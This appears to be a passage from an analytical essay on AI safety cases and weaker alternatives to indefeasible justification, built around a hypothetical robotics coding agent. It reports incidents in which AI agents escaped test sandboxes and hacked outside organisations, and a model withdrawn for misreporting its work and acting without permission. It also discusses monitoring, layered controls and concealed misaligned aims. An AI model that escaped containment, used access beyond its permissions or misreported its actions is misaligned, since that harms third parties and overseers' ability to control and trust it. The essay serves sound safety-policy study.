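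Anthropic concedes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties determine which safety arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in November, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block a release, or even training inside a company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Under OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, government evaluators would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but their job would be "not to approve or block deployments".

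An independent judge would still need a rule for deciding. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has called for international standards that would provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Until such definitions exist, a regulator would have to decide what "unacceptable" means much as the companies do now.

### The attack on Hugging Face

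Events in 2026 give some idea of how reliable developers' judgements have been. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment that OpenAI had trusted to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI explained in August that it had focused its monitoring especially on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The isolation failed instead during an evaluation.

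OpenAI had recorded this doubt in general terms. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published fifteen months before the attack, names "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy" as areas that could pose risks of severe harm. The company put them in a category for further research because they did not yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. Naming these areas is less specific than recording that a particular sandbox might fail during a particular kind of test. Still, people build sandboxes because something inside might get out, so a pre-mortem on the evaluation would very likely have considered that possibility.

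OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its sandboxes and permissions, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the company acknowledged that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations.

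OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The engineers who built the system knew exactly what had happened, so the replay mostly shows that it can catch an attack they had studied.

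In a second escape, on September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access despite the tighter controls. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds. Isolation failed again, but this time monitoring caught the escape, which supports OpenAI's decision not to depend on any single layer of safeguards. It is weaker evidence about monitoring after release, because OpenAI was watching its own computers.

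### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests. After staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, the company announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had assumed that the tests could not reach real systems, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly.

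Nothing in KTVU's account indicates that Anthropic had recorded this doubt beforehand, but the doubt is not obscure. The configuration error in the fifty hacking exercises made a model look harmless, while Anthropic's let a model do real damage. The same check of the equipment could have caught either error.

Other companies had made the same kind of mistake. Meta reported on August 5 that a misconfiguration during testing had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. In September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. These developers overlooked the same doubt within a few months of each other, most likely because they share a habit of not checking.

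Anthropic's first explanation shows how a developer can dismiss a doubt too quickly. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". (Mowshowitz takes the quotation from a list of complaints by Anthropic critic Nathan Calvin.) A faulty set-up explains how Claude could reach real organisations. Before setting the doubt aside, an assessor would also have to investigate whether Claude should have stopped when it reached them.

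In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and reported it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The number of issues is still informative, because each was a flaw that people could find once they looked.

### The release that OpenAI withdrew

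With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI found the problem before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model behaved worse than the previous version in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI already had tests for both doubts, so somebody had anticipated them. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the investigation sustained a defeater, and OpenAI changed its decision and cancelled the release. It hopes to train later models from the same base.

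The episode is encouraging about doubts that ordinary tests can settle. It has little bearing on strategically unsafe models, because GPT-6.1 Astra was openly unsafe and tests are good at catching openly unsafe models.

### Unimagined or unexamined?

A safety case can fail because of a doubt that no competent assessor could have been expected to think of, or because nobody investigated a familiar doubt. Only the first kind of failure would suggest that indefeasible justification is unattainable. The second kind means that the developer did not meet the standard.

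Most of the evidence from 2026 points to familiar doubts. Engineers have long known that isolation can fail and that people misconfigure equipment, and OpenAI was already testing for dishonesty and overreach. People who worked at the companies also blame a lack of care. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, though no court has yet tested that allegation.

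This is not very reassuring. OpenAI considered evaluations when it decided where to concentrate its monitoring, but gave other kinds of work higher priority. Indefeasible justification depends on judgements like this, and here experienced people with full access to the system got one wrong. Better evidence about how dangerous evaluations were might have corrected the judgement, but a more thorough search for doubts would not have.

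The other reason is that the public record covers only the failures that someone noticed. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching 141,000 runs for this kind of behaviour. Such a search is much less likely to find a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Familiar doubts would therefore dominate the record even if unfamiliar ones were common. Hindsight adds to the effect, since almost any failure looks foreseeable once someone has described it.

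Outsiders with better access may help to show whether a developer's list of credible doubts is complete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If the four organisations mainly find problems OpenAI's staff had already raised, the remedy is more work on those problems. But OpenAI's assessors will have less reason to believe that any list of doubts is complete if the outsiders keep finding problems nobody at the company had considered.

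## Which weaker standards could replace indefeasibility?

Whoever applies words such as "sufficient" and "very unlikely" must decide what they require. A company that wanted a more definite standard, but one easier to meet than indefeasibility, would have at least eight options. To compare them, suppose RobotCorp has built its safeguards, gathered evidence for them, and must now decide whether to let the coding agent write software for robots that work beside people. In the trial, Barrett and colleagues gave the funding decision to the head of product development, whose goal was to speed that work up. If the same person makes this decision, they would benefit from approving the agent's use, while factory workers would bear most of the physical risk.

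### Accepting a list of doubts

The simplest way to relax the standard is to write down the remaining doubts and accept them. RobotCorp would publish a list of known doubts and claim that the agent is safe enough to use despite them, and a named manager would sign the claim. A serious doubt missing from the list would overturn the claim, as would evidence that a listed doubt was worse than the manager believed.

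This can amount to the same thing as Assurance 2.0, depending on why the assessors accepted each doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility "does not mean that we must eliminate all doubts". Suppose two companies both list the doubt that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. One accepts it because tests show that physical limits stop the robots in time, whatever the agent does, and the other because the product is behind schedule. Only the first company has done what Assurance 2.0 requires, even though their lists are identical.

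In a hypothetical case, if a doubt could at worst lead to a $10 million loss, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company is wrong to dismiss it, the expected loss is $10,000. If the company limits expected loss to $20,000 per doubt and $150,000 in total, it can accept ten such doubts but not a hundred. The standard becomes weaker than Assurance 2.0 if the company drops these limits or sets them after seeing which doubts remain.

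Without limits, a manager can accept anything, including the high-severity doubts in RobotCorp's table. Bloomfield and Rushby also use indefeasibility as a "stopping condition" by which developers and assessors can judge when they have done enough, and a signature cannot serve that purpose. A public list with a name on it would let customers, workers and insurers read what the company accepted. This discourages recklessness when the reader is an insurer who can refuse to cover the robots, but a worker at a customer's factory probably has neither the expertise to judge the list nor the power to reject it.

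### A limit on tolerable risk

RobotCorp's top-level claim, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, already sets a limit on risk. The company could turn it into a standard of justification by adding a required level of confidence, such as 95%. RobotCorp would not have to resolve any particular doubt, as long as it was still confident enough, given all its doubts together, that the risk was below the limit. Evidence that raised the estimated risk above the limit or lowered confidence below the required level would overturn the claim.

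Somebody has to choose the limit, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a social and political question about who bears a risk and who benefits from it. In Britain, they write, a public inquiry into nuclear safety brought these questions together, and the Health and Safety Executive has published how it decides them. RobotCorp chose its limit alone, and a risk that one company finds tolerable can be too high for society. If 1,000 companies each ran an agent with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm per quarter, and their accidents were independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a year would be about 33%.

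The British rule that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" adds a second test. A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose another safeguard would halve RobotCorp's risk, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 per quarter. If the harm would cost $10 million, the safeguard saves $500 a quarter on average. RobotCorp would have to install it for $400 a quarter, and probably for $1,000, but not for $500,000. The claim could therefore fail because somebody invented a cheaper safeguard, even if the agent hadn't changed.

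The rule also makes alternatives relevant. Barrett and colleagues note that RobotCorp could raise productivity by training its engineers or buying better conventional tools, but they leave those options out of their scenario. They also acknowledge that nobody compared the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity. RobotCorp would need that comparison to apply the British rule.

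The calculations of confidence described earlier suggest that nobody can yet justify the necessary numbers for a frontier model. Supporters of the British rule can reply that engineers often know a safeguard is cheap and useful without knowing the exact risk. This is a good reason to adopt the rule, but following it shows only that the company made every reasonable improvement, and the system may still be dangerous. British practice therefore also treats risks above a certain level as intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce them, and the company needs a numerical estimate of the agent's risk to know whether it is below that level.

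### Permission that expires

RobotCorp could instead claim only that one version of the agent, with specified tools and permissions, is acceptable for one kind of work for three months. It could leave doubts about next year's model or other uses unresolved. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases", which developers revise as a system and the evidence about it change. Permission would end after three months, or earlier if someone changed the agent or monitoring contradicted an assumption. It is safer if permission lapses unless the person who can renew it does so.

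A new model version would trigger a new check, but one participant in the trial by Barrett and colleagues noticed that the agent may become more capable without triggering one. This could happen as it accumulates context and becomes familiar with the code and its reviewers, even though its model, tools and permissions stay the same. RobotCorp could respond by treating the stored context as part of the version and requiring a new check after a large build-up, though someone would still have to decide how large.

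Renewal can also become automatic when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose RobotCorp completes four quarters without unacceptable harm and knows nothing else about the agent. If it starts from the same ignorance as in the earlier calculations, the chance of harm in the next quarter is still 1 in 6. After forty quarters without such harm, it is 1 in 42. A good record therefore does little to show that the risk meets a target of 1 in 10,000, so the company has to re-examine its original reasons at each renewal.

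A better argument for short permissions is that they let people learn while the stakes are low. For systems too new to judge from experience, Barrett and colleagues advise designing decisions to increase understanding, for example through gradual deployment.

### Protections around the model

RobotCorp could instead claim that its whole system of people, machines and checks prevents unacceptable harm even if the model misbehaves, and make no claims about the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI, adding independently developed back-ups and further layers to the guards described earlier. The company that runs the system has to judge it, because the model's supplier cannot inspect that system.

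The company can then leave open many doubts about the agent's aims and abilities. In the trial, ten objections concerned oversight of the agent's code. According to Barrett and colleagues, four of them disappeared when the team stopped assuming that human reviewers would outperform the agent. The team now makes a testable claim about how much harmful code the checks must catch.

A weakness that several protections share would overturn the claim. Suppose each of three protections misses one dangerous event in 20. If they fail independently, all three miss the same event only once in 8,000. But if one event in 100 exploits a flaw common to all three, the system misses about 1 in 99, and improving each protection against the other events hardly helps. Barrett and colleagues identify one way this could happen at RobotCorp. If the agent helps build the tools that check its code, the tools may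 miss the same problems the agent misses.

Extra layers can also make a system harder to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on "normal accidents", which traces catastrophes to tightly connected parts that interact in complicated ways. They warn that protections must break such connections, not add to them. A company can partly meet this objection by choosing protections that act at different stages. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a system that is working, one that is in error, one that has stopped safely and one that has caused a loss. One protection can prevent errors, another can correct them, and a third can stop the system before it causes a loss. A device that limits a robot's force has little in common with a program that checks code, so a single flaw is less likely to defeat both.

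### Surviving a challenge

RobotCorp might give its safety case to independent reviewers whose job is to defeat it, and claim only that, with a specified level of access and amount of time, they found no objection that would change the decision. The reviewers could still have missed some doubts, and anyone who later found a serious one would overturn the claim. Assurance 2.0 also uses challengers, but it requires assessors to then judge that no credible doubt remains, which this weaker standard would not.

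The strength of such a claim depends on how well the reviewers find flaws. A company could measure this by planting errors in the case, which Barrett and colleagues suggest as a test for decision-makers. If reviewers find no real errors, their review supports the claim more when they caught nine of ten planted errors than when they caught two. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, so the test is a poor measure of how well reviewers would spot an unfamiliar hazard.

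Reviewers who only criticise the argument in front of them may also overlook what it leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest "counter-cases", structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each AI safety case. They object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. This history justifies caution, but it does not show that an opposing argument would be useless for a coding agent.

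A company that chooses and pays its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. In critical industries, the people who verify a system must be more independent of its developers when the stakes are higher. RobotCorp could follow that practice by letting its customers, whose employees work alongside the robots, choose the reviewers and block deployment if the safety case fails.

### A best estimate of the risk

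Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This could happen at RobotCorp if a team had to show that the agent is safe, because it would have a reason to stop looking once it had enough favourable evidence. If the team had to estimate the risk instead, it could report bad news and still have done its job.

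Under this standard, RobotCorp would claim only that its best estimate of the chance of unacceptable harm is, say, 1 in 1,000 per quarter. Any doubt could remain, as long as RobotCorp accounted for it in the estimate. New evidence would change the estimate, and managers would decide whether to accept the risk.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already brings together evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's criticism as an echo of an old debate among safety engineers about "paper safety", and they think it applies to how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. They are right that a risk assessment should come before the argument. But the incentive that Greenblatt's criticism suggests remains, because even a good safety case is supposed to conclude that the system is safe, and the people writing it usually want to reach that conclusion.

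A best estimate has a different weakness, because a single figure can hide how little anyone knows. Suppose half of RobotCorp's experts put the chance of harm at 1 in 100 and the other half put it at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, another common way to combine forecasts, is 1 in 1,000. The company could make the agent look five times safer by choosing a different average. It would also report 1 in 1,000 if a long record with similar agents had led all the experts to that figure, and there would then be much better reason to rely on it.

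Publishing the full range of estimates and the reasons for them would deal with much of this problem, but the company would still need a limit to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

### No worse than the alternatives

In the trial scenario, RobotCorp already considers its safety case for human-written code adequate, so it could claim that the agent's code is no more dangerous than its engineers' code. A supplier could make a similar claim about marginal risk, that its model adds little to the danger from models people can already use. Such claims would not have to resolve doubts that apply equally to both sides of the comparison. Evidence of a difference would overturn them, and so could a change in the alternative, such as a rival withdrawing its model. The organisation making the comparison usually decides whether it is fair.

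This standard makes sense when the company would actually use the alternative. Rejecting the agent would not protect factory workers if RobotCorp then shipped equally dangerous code written by its engineers. The standard works badly when each new agent is compared only with the one it replaces. If each may be 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth replacement could be almost seven times as risky as the original. The company can prevent this by comparing every agent with a fixed baseline, such as the code its engineers wrote in the year before it adopted its first agent.

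Even with a fixed baseline, people may accept a risk from one source but not an equal risk from another. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. If the public judged robots in the same way, a model's code would need to be much safer than an engineer's. Another, more practical reason to demand more of a model is that a flaw in a popular one may affect every company that uses it at once, whereas an engineer's bad habit affects one company.

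### A decision-maker who understands the case

As a last option, Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to claim, with supporting evidence, that they understand enough to make the decision. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that a rushed team or a language model can now produce a convincing document that nobody properly understands.

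The head of product development would have to understand the safety argument, the agent in its setting, the decision, and why the company is making that decision rather than another. Barrett and colleagues treat the last as a requirement that understanding the other three can't replace. Someone could know everything about the coding agent and still be answering the wrong question if better training for engineers would have solved the problem.

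For each subject, the decision-maker demonstrates five abilities. These are some of the tests that Barrett and colleagues designed for understanding the agent in its setting:

| Ability | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Rebuild the routes to harm with the safety case closed | The routes match those in the case, and the candidate can defend any additions |
| Explain | Write one page about the agent and its risks for a production-line operator | A reader without specialist knowledge can answer basic questions correctly |
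| Predict | Say how six undisclosed changes, such as halving the overseers' capacity, would affect the risk | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Search for new defeaters for 90 minutes without automated help | An expert judges at least two to be new and credible |
| Revise | Work out which claims would weaken if a key measurement proved unreliable | The answer follows Assurance 2.0's rules on confidence |

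A weaker standard is to understand enough to make the decision. It allows gaps in understanding if the decision does not depend on them, or if the decision-maker has good reason to trust someone who does understand. A failed test would overturn the claim to understand enough, as would discovering that the trusted expert did not understand the matter either.

A manager could pass every test, understand that the agent is dangerous, and approve it anyway. Barrett and colleagues can answer that they intend the assessment to accompany a sound safety case. That is a good answer if the assessment is an additional requirement, but an assessment that replaced indefeasibility would set no limit on the risk that a well-informed person could accept.

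Nobody has taken the tests yet, so their value is uncertain. But preparing them made team members who had helped build the case acknowledge gaps in their understanding. One wrote that they did not understand at all how the 1 in 10,000 target was derived, although the decision depended on it. Another warned that a polished argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

### Combinations, and harm that nobody can undo

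RobotCorp could use most of these standards together. It could make a claim about its protections as a whole, limit that claim to one version of the agent for three months, set a maximum risk, and also follow the British rule. Independent reviewers could then challenge the case, and assessors could accept the remaining doubts only within fixed limits. RobotCorp would compare a best estimate of the risk with the maximum, and the head of product development would take the tests before deciding. These steps would bring the company close to Assurance 2.0 again for this narrow claim.

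Comparison with other models is harder to combine with the other standards. An agent whose estimated risk is above the maximum should not pass because a rival's agent is no better, so a company that uses both standards has to say in advance that the maximum takes priority. Combining standards also adds less than it seems to if they all rely on the same evidence, because a fault in one set of tests can then mislead reviewers, assessors and forecasters alike.

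Bloomfield and Rushby advise asking how much harm a bad decision might do before anyone detects it, and whether anyone could recover from it. RobotCorp's worst accident might kill several people, but the company could then stop its robots to prevent another. If a developer used a far more capable coding agent in its own AI research, the worst result would be a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.

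Permission that expires is weakened most when people can't learn from mistakes, because it depends on their doing so. Barrett and colleagues explore such a case through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI far beyond human ability would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current techniques. In Barrett and colleagues' reconstruction, the argument includes the claims that the first lethal failure is final and that a misaligned system conceals its aims until people have lost control. If both are true, people can't rely on a year without incidents or on careful monitoring to give them a useful warning.

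Comparison with other models also stops being persuasive. One developer's restraint may achieve little if a rival is taking the same chance, but the rival's choice doesn't make the chance of catastrophe any smaller.

Limits on risk still make sense, but developers would find them almost impossible to meet. If the worst result were $1 trillion of damage, the chance of wrongly dismissing a doubt would have to be below 1 in 50 million to stay within RobotCorp's $20,000 limit. The British rule no longer gives clear guidance because nobody can put a sensible price on extinction, so almost any precaution looks proportionate, including not building the system. Accepting a list of doubts without any limit would offer no protection.

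A best estimate is still useful, mainly as a reason to stop. A developer that puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 does not need a more precise figure to make that decision. Independent challenge is useful for the same purpose, since finding a serious flaw is a good reason to stop, but failing to find one cannot justify going ahead. Tests of understanding become harder to design. Barrett and colleagues point out that people's judgement does not scale properly with the size of very large harms, and that it is harder to justify trusting experts on a kind of system that does not exist yet.

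Layered protection remains more useful than the other standards because it can reduce the danger whatever the developer believes about the model. For extreme harms, Barrett and colleagues call for both a safer design and strong, independent layers of defence. But no layer could repair the damage afterwards, and a very capable model might interfere with the remaining layers.

Barrett and colleagues also suspect it would be hard to dismiss every serious objection to the book's argument. If nobody can establish either safety or catastrophe beyond credible doubt, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Requiring indefeasible justification puts that burden on the developer, while accepting a best estimate or a comparison shifts part of it to the people who object.

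| Standard | Claim about the coding agent | Doubts that may remain | What would overturn the claim | Who decides | If harm is catastrophic and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed doubts | Safe enough despite these known doubts | Any on the list; only small ones under Assurance 2.0 | A serious unlisted doubt, or a listed one that proves worse | A named manager | No protection without limits; very hard to meet with them |
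| Tolerable risk | Risk is below a limit and as low as reasonably practicable | Any that leave enough confidence | Higher risk, lower confidence or a cheaper safeguard | The company or a regulator | Nobody can yet justify the numbers |
| Expiring permission | This version is acceptable for this work for three months | Those about later versions and other uses | Expiry, a change or a warning from monitoring | Whoever can renew it | Loses most of its force |
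| Layered protection | The whole system prevents harm even if the model misbehaves | Many about the model | A weakness that the layers share | The company running the system | Keeps the most value, but cannot rely on recovery |
| Independent challenge | Capable reviewers failed to defeat the case | Those the reviewers missed | A later challenge that succeeds | The reviewers, or an authority that uses their findings | Can justify stopping, but not going ahead |
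| Best estimate | The risk is probably about this large | Any that the estimate takes into account | New evidence changes the figure | Managers, using the forecasters' figure | Useful mainly as a reason to stop |
| Comparison | No more dangerous than the alternative | Those that apply equally to both | A difference between the two, or a change in the alternative | Usually the organisation making the comparison | Loses most of its force |
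| Understanding | The decision-maker understands enough to decide | Gaps that do not affect the decision, or that a trusted expert covers | A failed test, or an expert who did not understand | The decision-maker, with assessors | A useful addition, but sets no limit on risk |
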